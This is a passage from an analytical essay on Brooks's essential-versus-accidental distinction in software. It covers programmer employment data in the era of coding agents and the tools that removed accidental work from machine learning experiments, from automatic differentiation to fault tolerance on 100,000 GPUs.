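Customers can also get more software by sharing it, without any extra programming. Brooks says that in the 1950s and 1960s, study after study found that firms would not use off-the-shelf packages for payroll or stock control because their needs were too specialised. By the 1980s, such packages sold widely. Brooks thought the cause was the falling price of hardware relative to software. He didn't think the packages or the firms' needs had changed much. In his example, a 1960 buyer spent an eighth of the computer's price on a custom payroll program. The same share of a $50,000 machine's price is $6,250, which at Brooks's rates paid for about three weeks of a programmer's time.

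Packaged software reduces the programming needed to supply a given number of firms. If 100 firms each commission a payroll program that takes a year to write, they need 100 years of programming in total. A single package that takes ten years to write could serve all of them. For programmers to keep their jobs, the lower price would have to attract many firms that could not have afforded a program of their own.

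Spreadsheets moved some programming work from programmers to users. Brooks wrote that users routinely did jobs with spreadsheets and simple databases that programmers would once have written COBOL programs to do. An accounts clerk who writes spreadsheet formulas to work out overtime is doing a kind of programming, but labour statistics don't count her as a programmer. Headcounts of programmers therefore understate how much programming people do.

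### Cheaper programming or cheaper computers?

Programming hardly existed as an occupation in the early 1950s. By 1980 the United States had more than 300,000 programming jobs, and during the dot-com boom around 2000 it had more than 700,000, according to Fortune (2025). The number more than doubled over those two decades while packaged software and spreadsheets took over much custom work.

Cheaper hardware may explain some of what looks like a Jevons effect here, because computers were getting cheaper much faster than programming was. Brooks wrote in 1986 that computer performance for a given price had risen a millionfold in 30 years. A firm with its first computer needs software whatever software costs, so cheaper hardware raises *A* in the demand formula.

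Suppose the cost of writing software halved between 1980 and 2000, while the number of programming jobs grew by a factor of 2.3. If nothing else had changed, the elasticity of demand for software would have been about 2.2. If cheaper computers alone had tripled the demand for software, the elasticity would have been only about 0.6, and cheaper programming by itself would have reduced the number of jobs. The job counts are consistent with both cases, so we can't tell from them alone whether cheaper programming added or removed jobs.

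Estimating the elasticity directly would require a price per unit of software, and there is no agreed unit. US national accounts don't solve the problem, because they value the software that firms write for themselves by what the firms pay their developers. If the same staff write twice as many programs for the same pay, the figures don't change.

Since 2000 the number of programming jobs has fallen by about half, while the number of software developers has grown. US statistics count programmers, who mostly write code to other people's designs, separately from developers, who work out what users need and design the software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* gives a narrower count of 121,200 programmers in 2024 and forecasts a 6% fall by 2034. The bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* (2026) counts 1.72 million developers in 2025 and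 forecasts 10% growth by 2035. The bureau had forecast 17.9% growth for the decade from 2023.

A tool that speeds up only coding can produce this split. By Jones's figure, coding takes 30% of the effort on a large project. If coding becomes five times faster, the cost of the whole project falls by a factor of 1.3. At an elasticity of 1.3, output rises by 43%, so people spend 43% more hours on design, testing and other work, but 71% fewer on coding. Total hours rise by 9%. Employers may also have given the same job a new title, which would make the real split smaller than it looks.

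### Software output and jobs in 2026

Coding agents offer a cleaner test than earlier tools, because they make software cheaper to write without making computers cheaper. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, gathered public data on software output up to the autumn of 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, developers uploaded code to GitHub 80% more often than a year earlier. Uploads had previously grown by an average of 15% a year. The number of new Python packages on the main public registry grew by 1% a year between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and February 2025, when Anthropic previewed Claude Code, and by 23% a year after that. For Rust packages, growth rose from 19% to 123% a year. Malo and colleagues caution that spam and changes in the registries' rules may have contributed.

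These figures measure code, but the demand formula is about software that people use. Demirer and colleagues found that releases have risen much less than code, and that new apps have brought little extra use.

Coding agents could also reverse the shift to packaged software that Brooks described, because a firm may again be able to afford to write its own payroll program. In a 2026 McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because its staff could build the same functions with coding agents. The survey didn't measure how much spending this displaced.

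US national accounts show no shift toward in-house software so far. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. The in-house share would not count extra programs written by the same staff, but that omission would not explain why the packaged share grew.

The number of programming jobs has kept growing, but growth slowed sharply after ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board measured this in *AI and Coder Employment*, using a large US household survey to follow occupations that involve a lot of programming, which cover about 3.7% of workers. They found that the slowdown did not come from the industries in which coders work, and suggest that its cause was specific to the occupation.

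Slower growth is compatible with a wide range of elasticities, because the gain in finished software is still modest. If AI makes developers 1.3 times as productive, as the figures for releases suggest, an elasticity of 0.5 cuts programming hours by 12%, and an elasticity of 1.3 raises them by 8%. The pandemic hiring boom and the slump that followed could easily hide a change of that size.

Some people in the industry already claim a Jevons effect. In IT Brew's *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard*, Asher Bantock of the venture capital firm SignalFire says that engineers who become more productive always have a backlog to move on to. His firm found that large technology companies hired 11% fewer engineers than in 2019, while their overall hiring fell 25%. This suggests that demand for engineers held up better than demand for other staff, but a Jevons effect would require total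 engineering work to rise.

### Why are young developers struggling?

The job market is much weaker for people starting out. International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026* (2026) cites Stanford research showing that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 20% since 2024.

The most detailed evidence covers all occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month in the records of ADP, a payroll company. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the other three fifths. The exposed group is therefore 19% smaller than if it had kept pace. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employers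 mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from books and courses more easily than knowledge from experience. They also found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them. But they call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

Interest rates are the main rival explanation. Lee (2025), in *New evidence strongly suggests AI is killing jobs for young programmers*, quotes a recruiter who blamed the first slump on the rise in US rates in 2022, which led to layoffs and less money for start-ups. The timing supports him, since about three fifths of the fall in Indeed's index of job postings for software developers came before ChatGPT. The index fell from 233.9 in February 2022 to 142.5 when ChatGPT came out, and to 78.1 in October 2026.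 Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google also blamed interest rates for the gap among young workers. Yet the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the fifths most and least exposed to AI fell only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points.

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation made more difference, cutting the gap to 9.1 points. Adjusting for remote work and interest rates as well cut it to 8.0, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt jobs for graduates. But if AI mainly affects work that people learn at university, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and young workers' employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had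 already diverged during the pandemic.

Another possibility is that universities produced too many programmers. According to The Korea Times' *As coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026), the number of recent computer science and computer engineering graduates in the United States tripled in a decade to about 362,000 in 2024. About 7.1% of recent graduates in these subjects are unemployed. A glut would explain why many of them can't find work, but it shouldn't reduce the number of young developers in jobs, which has fallen.

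In *More H-1Bs Than There Are Computer Jobs*, Miano (2026) blames foreign workers for the slump. He writes for a group that campaigns for lower immigration. He compares the 41,060 computer jobs the US added in the year to May 2025 with 52,938 new workers on H-1B visas, which are for skilled foreign staff. But the first figure is a net change, and employers also hire to replace people who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers alone. The visa programme also began decades before the slump.

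Hiring has partly recovered since Indeed's index reached a low of 61.1 in May 2025, but mostly for experienced people. According to Expansión's *Hay más empleos para programadores, pero la IA complica el camino* (2026), experienced developers accounted for 71% of the growth in developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026. This could be because agents write more of the code and firms need people to choose the work and check it, or because money is tight and experienced applicants are easy to find. Wages might help separate the two explanations, because firms that need more experienced people should have to pay them more, while a surplus of applicants should hold their pay down.

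## Is there a fixed line between essential and accidental?

If firms now want experienced developers to choose and check what agents build, they are paying for something close to what Brooks called essential work. How long tools will be unable to do that work depends partly on what "essential" means. When Luu criticised Brooks's paper, many readers told him that Brooks had obviously meant something else, but they disagreed about what. Writers on software use at least three definitions, and the same work can be essential under one and accidental under another.

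### Three definitions

Brooks defined the essential work as forming a program's concepts and the accidental work as representing them. He counted algorithms among the concepts, so some of what a programmer invents is essential even if the client never hears of it.

In *Out of the Tar Pit*, Moseley and Marks (2006) defined essential complexity as what belongs to the problem as its users see it, and accidental complexity as everything the team could ignore in an ideal world. Something is accidental if there is any possible way to build a system that users would accept as correct without dealing with it. A loop counter, for example, is accidental because a user who has never heard of one can't need it. Moseley and Marks suggested assuming that the ideal tools are general-purpose, because nothing would be essential in an ideal world where somebody had already written the whole program.

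In the payroll program, the hours that employees worked are essential because the program has to remember them. A stored total of each person's yearly pay is accidental because the program could add up the payslips whenever someone asks. If a program keeps the two apart, it should still give correct answers, perhaps very slowly, after a programmer deletes the accidental parts. Moseley and Marks believed that most of the changing data in typical systems is accidental, though they did not measure it. They therefore rejected Brooks's view that most of the remaining complexity is essential. Part of the disagreement is about what "essential" means, because Brooks would presumably count designing the stored total as conceptual work, and therefore essential.

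Moseley and Marks's definition is less clear when users can say what they want without saying how to find it. A manager might ask for the cheapest possible staff rota, for example. Moseley and Marks were inclined to call the method of finding it accidental, while admitting that the boundary blurs in such cases. Under Brooks's definition, inventing the method is essential.

Under the third definition, essential difficulty is what no possible tool could remove. Luu reads Brooks this way, and Brooks encouraged this reading by writing that the nature of software made a silver bullet unlikely ever to appear. Only this definition sets a permanent limit on what tools can do, but applying it requires knowing about tools that nobody has invented.

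Other writers add to the confusion. *Simplify!* counts requirements such as speed as essential, along with legal, economic and technical constraints, but prefers Moseley and Marks's definition, under which work on speed is accidental. ACCU's *Reasoning about Complexity* defines accidental complexity as whatever is in the solution but not in the problem, and acknowledges that there is no good measure of it yet.

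### Four tasks under each definition

| Task | Conceptual or representational work | Demanded by the user's problem or not | Beyond any possible tool or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeing memory by hand | Accidental | Accidental | Accidental |
| Fitting a spelling checker into a small machine | Unclear | Accidental | Accidental |
| Parsing another program's log files | Partly essential | Mostly accidental | Mostly accidental |
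| Handling a lost reply from another machine | Partly essential | Partly essential | A small part essential |

The definitions agree only about memory management, which is accidental under all of them. In languages such as C, a programmer has to release each piece of memory when the program has finished with it. Brooks classed mistakes in this work as representational, the program's user has never heard of the work, and a garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory automatically, removes it. But for someone writing a garbage collector, or an operating system such as OS/360, managing memory is the problem to be solved, and so is essential.

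Luu takes the spelling checker example from the programmer James Hague, who noted that writing one was a serious engineering problem in the mid-1980s because machines were so limited. A dictionary of 100,000 eight-letter words takes 800,000 bytes, so on a machine with 256,000 bytes of memory, the programmer has to invent a compact way to store the words and a fast way to search them. Brooks classed fitting a program within limits of space and speed as accidental, but he classed algorithms as essential. Here the programmer fits the program into the machine by inventing an algorithm, so Brooks's definition doesn't make clear whether the work is essential or accidental.

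The work is accidental by Moseley and Marks's definition, because users only want to see their misspelled words and an ideal computer has no speed limits. The rule in *Simplify!* makes it essential if the customer insists on that machine. It is accidental under the third definition, but we know this only because memory became cheap. Someone in 1986 would have had to forecast the price of memory to say so.

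Parsing log files shows why estimates of the accidental share differ so much. Brooks treated the arbitrary demands of other people's formats as essential, under the heading of conformity. Luu counts work as accidental when it exists only because of an arbitrary quirk, and he points out that with more uniform log files he could have used a search tool and written no code. Neither man timed anything, but Brooks put the accidental share at half or less, and Luu puts it far above nine tenths for his own daily work. For one data query, Luu doesn't believe that more than 1% of the complexity was essential, which would put the ceiling on productivity gains at a hundredfold or more.

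The last task is the most likely to involve difficulty that no tool could remove. Suppose the payroll program sends a payment to the bank and gets no reply. The request may have been lost, or the bank may have paid and its reply been lost. Sending the payment again could pay someone twice, and giving up could leave them unpaid. Under Brooks's definition, detecting this case and deciding how to handle it is essential. Moseley and Marks treat the order in which things happen as accidental because users rarely mention it, but users do care what happens if the bank is unreachable on payday.

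Tools can do most of the work of handling a lost connection between a payroll program and a bank. If the program numbers each payment and the bank ignores repeats, a library can safely resend a payment until the bank answers. But while the connection is down, no tool on the payroll side can find out whether the bank has paid, so somebody still has to decide what the program should do while it waits.

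### If Brooks had written in 1952

David Harel challenged the division between essential and accidental difficulty by imagining that Brooks had published the same claims in 1952. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refired*, Brooks reports Harel's argument that programmers then wrote small programs alone, the equivalent of 100 to 200 lines in a modern language, and found them just as formidable as later programmers found theirs. Over the next 25 years those tasks became about ten times easier. Harel thought an argument that would have failed so badly in 1952 shouldn't persuade anyone in 1986.

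Brooks replied that nobody could have made the argument in 1952, because accidental difficulties plainly dominated programming then. He also corrected the history, noting that a complex program written by about eight programmers was processing the 1950 census on a Univac in 1952, and that General Electric had a payroll system of more than 80,000 words by 1956.

The correction matters less than the first reply, which fits what Backus and colleagues wrote in 1957 about how much of the work was coding. But this shows only that programmers in the 1950s could recognise the accidental difficulties they complained about most, not that Brooks could recognise all of those of the 1980s. Luu compares him to a programmer in 1955 who thinks no language can be better than assembly, and says he has met people this century who still believe assembly is about as productive as any other language.

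Harel also objected that ten years was too short to judge. Brooks answered that the people promoting new methods promised quick results, and that forecasters had never been good at seeing more than a decade ahead. He added that a tenfold gain over 40 years would be "hardly magical". Luu finds this inconsistent, because if less than nine tenths of the work is accidental, removing the accidental part can't give a tenfold gain in any number of years. The inconsistency disappears if some of the gain comes from reducing the essential work, as Brooks had recommended all along, because the original amount of essential work then no longer limits the gain.

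Harel's own proposal was a modelling method called the Vanilla Framework. Brooks thought it might prove revolutionary, since modelling addresses the essence. In *From Play-In Scenarios to Code*, Harel (2001) wrote that later research had only supported his optimism. He described a way to go from requirements, recorded in a user-friendly form, to a full model of the system and then to the finished program. If this worked for ordinary software, it would come close to the ideal world of Moseley and Marks, in which a computer runs the requirements directly.

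### Buying the essence

Brad Cox, who co-founded a company that sold software components, compared programmers to colonial gunsmiths who made every part by hand. In *There Is a Silver Bullet*, Cox (1990) argued that the silver bullet was a market in reusable, interchangeable parts that people could assemble into programs as homeowners assemble plumbing. He called this a cultural change rather than a technology. Gun buyers had needed nearly 50 years to get interchangeable parts. After seven years in business, Cox's company still struggled to design components that were both useful and reusable, keep them working on new machines, and sell them to programmers who preferred to build everything themselves.

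Brooks said that he enthusiastically agreed with using components to attack the essence, and that Cox had misread him as saying the essence was beyond attack. Cox's argument does not contradict the 1986 forecast, since he was describing a slow change across a whole industry. But Brooks's agreement makes it harder to treat the essence as a fixed amount of work. If a team can buy components instead of doing some of the essential work itself, the essential share of its project depends on what others have already built and are willing to sell.

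Luu uses the same concession against Brooks's low expectations of new languages. Programmers save the same hours whether they buy a package for matching patterns in text or use a language that includes one, and the same goes for a complete web server. If the package reduces essential difficulty, so does the language, and Brooks had no grounds for thinking languages could remove only accidental difficulty.

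Luu is right that Brooks can't sort tools this way, but we can still sort the hours a tool saves by whether the programmer would have spent them working out a method or writing one down. Some gains that look like the removal of accidental difficulty then turn out to be mixed. In Prechelt's comparison of seven languages, for example, most of the volunteers relied on a built-in search, while the students designed their own. Since Brooks counted algorithms as essential, part of the scripting languages' advantage probably came from essential work that the volunteers never had to do. Estimates of the accidental share based on measured speedups therefore tend to be too high.

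### Work that nobody attempts yet

A more serious problem with setting any limit on productivity gains is that people don't attempt jobs that involve too much friction. Luu argues that to limit future gains correctly, Brooks would have had to think of problems that no reasonable person in 1986 would have tried to solve.

Suppose a programmer has a 40-hour job, half of it accidental. She would also like to do a second job, but she never starts it because it would take 2,000 hours, all but 10 of them accidental. For the work she does, *f* is 0.5, and perfect tools could make her at most twice as fast. For both jobs together, 2,010 of the 2,040 hours are accidental, so *f* is about 0.985 and perfect tools could make her up to 68 times as fast. A time study would find only the first value of *f*, because it would record no hours for the job she never started.

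The second figure overstates the value of better tools to her, but it shows that *f* depends on which jobs are counted, and that better tools add jobs to the list. Luu goes further and calls the future accidental share effectively unbounded, a claim that is no easier to check than the claim of a permanent ceiling.

### Does business software have an essence at all?

Mark Seemann, a programmer who has mostly worked on business software, doubts that essential complexity is fixed. In *How does software development relate to reality?* (2020), he sums up Brooks's view as *c* = *E* + *a*, where total complexity is a constant essential part plus an accidental part that tools can shrink. He then imagines a firm with a standard price list, where someone senior agrees to special terms for a huge order from the German government. Later the French government asks for something similar and a different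 person agrees to different terms, so a programmer who looks for a rule behind both deals won't find one.

He also repeats a story from the software consultant Dan North about users who insisted that a new system print its data. They needed the printouts so that they could type the figures into another system, and were astonished to learn that the first system could send them there directly. This story is awkward for Moseley and Marks, whose definition relies on users understanding their own problem. They admitted that this assumption might be optimistic. Brooks avoids the difficulty because he never assumed that clients know what they want.

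In the comments on Seemann's essay, a reader named Suda replied that even when software creates a new way of working, someone must decide what it should do before anyone can build it. That seems right. If the firm has no rule for large government orders but wants the program to handle them, somebody has to make one up, and Brooks would call that essential work. So Seemann's example is evidence against the idea that the amount of essential work is fixed, but not against the category itself.

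Brooks's argument didn't need the amount of essential complexity to be fixed either. He had described firms that changed their payroll procedures to suit a software package. In 1995 he quoted the consultant Lars Sodahl, who thought that most of the complexity in systems work was a symptom of badly run organisations, and that modelling this complexity in programs only preserved the mess. Brooks agreed that not all complexity was inevitable.

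### Description, forecast or permanent limit

The distinction is useful for describing one job, done by particular people at a particular time, as long as whoever applies it says which definition they mean. Even then, people may disagree about individual cases. Luu cites the software consultant Michael Feathers, who has observed that one person's essential complexity is another's accidental complexity. To check, two people could separately sort the same month of logged bugs by Brooks's rule and count how often they agree. If they rarely agreed, an estimate that *f* is a half rather than nine tenths would mean little.

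A forecaster also has to specify which jobs and tools the forecast covers. Brooks's ten-year forecast about single developments was fairly specific, and it didn't depend on where the line between essential and accidental falls. Luu objects that nobody can say what counts as a single improvement. That is a fair objection in close cases, but one product that made its users ten times as productive would clearly have counted.

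The evidence for a permanent limit is much weaker. Brooks defended his pessimism by asking whether it was gloomy of Einstein to say that nothing travels faster than light, or of Gödel to show that some things can't be computed. But experiments support Einstein's limit and Gödel had a proof, while Brooks relied on his judgement of how programmers spend their time. Steve Lukasik of Northrop, a physicist by training, wrote to him that general principles might one day explain the complexity of software, as the kinetic theory of gases had explained the disorder of molecules. Brooks thought it very unlikely that the uncoordinated work of many minds would follow exact rules, but he admitted that he had not done the analysis Lukasik asked for, and that the theory of information it required was "quite beyond me".

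A boundary that moves can make part of Brooks's case untestable. If his defenders reclassify every tool that exceeds the ceiling as an attack on the essence, no speedup can count against the claim that removing accidental difficulty brings limited gains. Brooks himself put Harel's and Cox's proposals on the essential side. In Cox's case this was consistent with his earlier position, since he had listed buying software among the attacks on the essence in 1986. Brooks also did not expect AI to bring a tenfold gain of any kind, so if coding agents made ordinary software ten times faster to deliver, he would have been wrong about AI whichever side of the line the savings fell on. His ten-year forecast would still stand, because the decade ended in 1996.

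His estimate that about half the work is accidental is also testable, but only if researchers label each hour of work as accidental or essential before a new tool arrives. They could then see whether the tool reduces only the hours they labeled accidental or also those they labeled essential.

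## Which difficulties of machine learning research have tools already removed?

Several tools have done for machine learning experiments what compilers and time-sharing did for other software. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new kind of layer helps a neural network recognise objects in photographs. Her data are labelled photographs, some of which she sets aside. Her model is a program that guesses what a photograph shows, using many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the computer runs the model on a batch of photographs, measures how wrong the guesses are with a number called the loss, changes every weight slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. She then evaluates the trained model on the photographs she set aside and compares it with the same network without the new layer.

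### A gradient by hand

To know which way to change the weights, the training program needs the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Researchers used to work this out with calculus and then code the result. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one prediction is small enough to show every step:

```
h_j = x_1*a_1j + x_2*a_2j      (sum for hidden unit j)
r_j = max(h_j, 0)              (negative sums become zero)
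p   = r_1*b_1 + r_2*b_2        (prediction)
L   = (p - y)^2                (loss; y is the correct answer)
```

Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2 and the correct answer is 5. The first hidden unit has weights 1 and 1, so its sum is 3. The second has weights 1 and −2, so its sum is −3, which becomes zero. With second-layer weights of 2 and 1, the prediction is 6 and the loss is 1.

The chain rule of calculus gives the gradient by working backwards from the loss. Each line of the table multiplies an earlier result by the derivative of one step.

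| Derivative of the loss with respect to | Rule | Value |
|---|---|---|
| the prediction | 2(*p* − *y*) | 2 |
| the second-layer weights *b* | derivative for *p* × *r* | 6 and 0 |
| the hidden outputs *r* | derivative for *p* × *b* | 4 and 2 |
| the hidden sums *h* | derivative for *r* if *h* is positive, otherwise 0 | 4 and 0 |
| the first unit's weights | derivative for its *h* × each input | 4 and 8 |
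| the second unit's weights | derivative for its *h* × each input | 0 and 0 |

Subtracting a hundredth of the gradient from each weight moves the prediction to about 5.43 and cuts the loss from 1 to about 0.19. In Python, with NumPy, a library for arrays of numbers, the hand-written version looks like this:

```
h = x @ a
r = np.maximum(h, 0)
p = r @ b
loss = ((p - y) ** 2).sum()

grad_p = 2 * (p - y)
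grad_b = r.T @ grad_p
grad_r = grad_p @ b.T
grad_h = grad_r * (h > 0)
grad_a = x.T @ grad_h
```

The last five lines are the table again. With PyTorch, a library that includes automatic differentiation, one line replaces them, provided the researcher has marked `a` and `b` as weights that need gradients:

```
h = x @ a
r = torch.relu(h)
p = r @ b
loss = ((p - y) ** 2).sum()
loss.backward()
```

PyTorch records each operation as it runs. It has a derivative formula for every basic operation, so `backward` can go through the record in reverse and multiply the derivatives, as in the table. In the official tutorial *Learning PyTorch with Examples*, Johnson says writing the backward pass by hand is manageable for a two-layer network but "very hairy" for a large one.

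### Which errors disappear

Automatic differentiation prevents mistakes in the calculus and in its translation into code. Forgetting the factor `(h > 0)` above would give 2 and 4 for the second unit's weights instead of zeros. The program would run without an error and change two weights that had no effect on the prediction. Lecturers therefore taught students to check their gradients, and Krishna (2025) still recommends comparing a hand-derived gradient with a numerical one. For example, adding 0.01 to the first unit's first weight raises the loss from 1 to 1.0404, a rate of 4.04, which is close to the gradient of 4 in the table.

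Automatic differentiation also prevents mismatches between the code that computes the loss and the code that computes its gradient. According to Stanford's neural networks course CS231n, a researcher who derives gradients by hand has to do so again when she changes the loss. With PyTorch, she edits one line. This saves work each time she changes the model or the loss, but only once for someone who trains the same network a hundred times with different settings.

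Mistakes in the model itself remain. Forgetting the bias, a constant that networks usually add to each sum, causes no error message, as notes from Princeton point out. Automatic differentiation then produces the exact gradient of the wrong network, much as a type checker accepts a payroll program that starts overtime at the wrong hour. The tool also makes a small new mistake possible. PyTorch adds each gradient to the one it stored before, so slides from the University of Illinois teach students to reset the stored values to zero. Without the reset, a second pass over the same example would give 8 and 16 for the first unit's weights instead of 4 and 8.

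The numerical method needs no calculus, but it doesn't replace automatic differentiation because it needs at least one extra run of the model for every weight. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) compares the two on a formula with 50 variables. Computing the gradient took about 29 times as long as evaluating the formula with the numerical method, and twice as long with the backward method. For the backward method, this ratio barely depends on the number of weights, but the method has to keep intermediate results in memory.

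In Brooks's terms, nearly all the work these tools removed was accidental. Once a researcher has written the model and the loss, the gradient follows from fixed rules and she has nothing left to decide, just as a FORTRAN programmer who had written the formula for the root had no registers to choose. But Baydin and colleagues note that a derivative written out as a formula can reveal something about the problem, which a researcher who never derives it may miss.

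Linnainmaa published the backward method of computing derivatives in 1970, and Speelpenning automated it for general programs in 1980. Baydin and colleagues found that machine learning researchers had made little use of general-purpose automatic differentiation until very recently. That field and machine learning hardly knew of each other's work.

### The rest of the experiment

Tools also took over other parts of an experiment, and most of these parts resemble one of the frictions Brooks described.

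| Work | What handles it now | Closest case in Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving gradients | Automatic differentiation | High-level languages |
| Writing code for graphics chips | Libraries of ready-made routines | High-level languages, bought software |
| Running a model before seeing inside it | Immediate execution | Time-sharing |
| Feeding in data | Standard data loaders | Unified environments |
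| Keeping records of runs | Experiment trackers | Unified environments |
| Combining gradients across machines | Built-in communication routines | Unified environments |

The network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 shows how much of this work people once did themselves. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that they wrote their own code to run convolution, the network's main operation, on GPUs (graphics chips that do many calculations at once). The network had 60 million weights, too many to train on one GPU with 3 gigabytes of memory, so they split it across two GPUs that exchanged data only at certain layers. Each training run took five to six days.

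Dividing the network also changed its design. Krizhevsky and colleagues had to run trials to choose which layers should communicate between the two GPUs. Using two GPUs also let them fit a larger network, which made fewer errors than a single-GPU network with half as many units in each convolutional layer. As with the spelling checker on a small machine, the work of dividing the network is hard to call purely accidental.

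GPU libraries such as NVIDIA's cuDNN now supply fast convolution routines. As with other libraries, some of the work they save is essential, in this case finding a fast way to do convolution. Researchers can also write GPU code in ordinary array notation using CuPy, which accepts NumPy's syntax and can replace NumPy in most cases (Tokui, Okuta and colleagues, 2019, *Chainer*).

Early frameworks removed much of the GPU programming but introduced new difficulties. In Theano, Caffe and the first versions of TensorFlow, a researcher's program first built a graph, a description of the calculation, which the framework ran afterwards. A print statement inside the model showed the name of a step instead of its value, and ordinary debuggers could not be used to inspect the calculation as it ran. In TensorFlow, even an "if" needed special operators.

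Chainer, released in 2015, ran each operation immediately and recorded the graph as it went, and PyTorch adopted the same approach. Print statements and debuggers worked again, and researchers no longer had to wait through a long compilation before a run. Brooks credited time-sharing with the same immediacy. Researchers could also write a model's loops as ordinary Python loops. In one of Johnson's examples, a model randomly picks a different number of terms on each pass, and `backward` still computes the correct gradient.

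The static graph had one real advantage, because a framework that has the whole calculation in advance can merge steps and remove duplicates (*TorchProbe*, 2023). In *PyTorch*, Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) considered a 10% loss of speed acceptable for a much simpler tool, but not a 100% loss. By the formula of Kennedy and colleagues, a tool that halves writing time and runs at 90% of the speed saves time overall until running a program with it takes ten times as long as writing one. Most small experiments probably fall below that limit, but a training run of several months doesn't. TensorFlow and other frameworks later added dynamic graphs too (*Machine Learning in Python*, 2020).

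Researchers used to write data-loading code for every project. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote Python code that cut random patches out of the images and mirrored them on the CPU while the GPUs trained on the previous batch. In PyTorch, a researcher writes one function that returns the number of examples and another that fetches a given example. The loader handles the shuffling, batching and parallel loading, but the researcher still has to decide which patches to cut.

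Experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases store the settings and results of each run, so a researcher can look up months later which learning rate produced a particular curve. They come close to the shared database that Brooks suggested for teams.

Researchers who train on several GPUs usually give each one a copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The GPUs add up their gradients and make the same change to every copy's weights. PyTorch provides routines that add the gradients across GPUs, so researchers using a modest number of machines no longer write the communication code.

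### What large training runs add

Running the same method on thousands of GPUs creates difficulties that a researcher with one GPU rarely meets. Each GPU must wait for the combined gradient before starting its next step, so one broken part stops all of them. *MoFa* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to save a copy of the weights and everything else needed to continue, called a checkpoint, at intervals. After a failure, the engineers restart from the last checkpoint and lose the work done since.

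Failures become frequent simply because there are so many parts. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that among 100,000 network links that each last five years on average, the first failure comes in less than half an hour. Five years divided by 100,000 is about 26 minutes.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026), a paper from Meta, classifies 678 unexpected interruptions during the training of a language model on about 32,000 GPUs. The table shows some of the causes.

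| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices attached to the server, such as disks | 122 | 18.0% |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU calculation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Numerical errors and silent corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |

About 78% of the interruptions came from hardware. Automatic systems handled most failures, so the job still spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. The lost 3% to 5% is equivalent to leaving 1,000 to 1,600 GPUs idle.

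The numerical errors were few but took far more human work. Sometimes a calculation produces a value that is "not a number", and because the copies add up their gradients, one such value can spoil every copy in a single step. In silent corruption, a faulty chip returns a wrong number without warning. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 of these interruptions to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. They then built a tool that repeats identical training on a server and compares the results. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate of one silent corruption every week or two while training its Gemini models.

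Some numerical failures are essential difficulties. A learning rate that is too high can also make the numbers grow without limit, and choosing it is part of designing the experiment. A researcher may not be able to tell from the loss alone whether the cause is a faulty chip or a flaw in her experiment's design.

A part that slows down without failing can be harder to find than one that fails, because all the others wait for it. *MCCL* cites measurements showing that slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. Meta's engineers wrote software that finds the GPU the rest are waiting for. When they deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in smaller jobs, the software identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

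Tools have made large training runs much more reliable. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a report that dealing with failures took 56% of the training time of OPT-175B, a language model Meta released in 2022. For Meta's later Llama 3, *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, but more than 90% of the time still went to training.

At 100,000 GPUs, failures became a problem again. Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting the whole job took up to 10, which leaves 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. Restarts were slow partly because setting up the connections between GPUs took about 200 seconds with 98,000 of them, compared with 17 seconds with 16,000. Salpekar and colleagues divide the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model, so that when a GPU fails, only its group restarts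 while the others continue. This cut the interruption to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80%. The run gets 1.8 times as much useful training time, but the gain comes from removing a difficulty that hardly existed at 32,000 GPUs.

A message between GPUs in different buildings took 30 times as long to arrive as one within a rack, so Meta's engineers keep each group of GPUs inside one building and send only the combined gradients between buildings. Krizhevsky and colleagues had made a similar compromise with two GPUs.

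The solution for failures also raised the research question of whether the model gets worse because it learns from fewer examples per step while a group is restarting. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs and found no significant effect on the final model, though training became less steady. They had to extrapolate to the full size of 100,000 GPUs, because a comparison at that size would cost too much.

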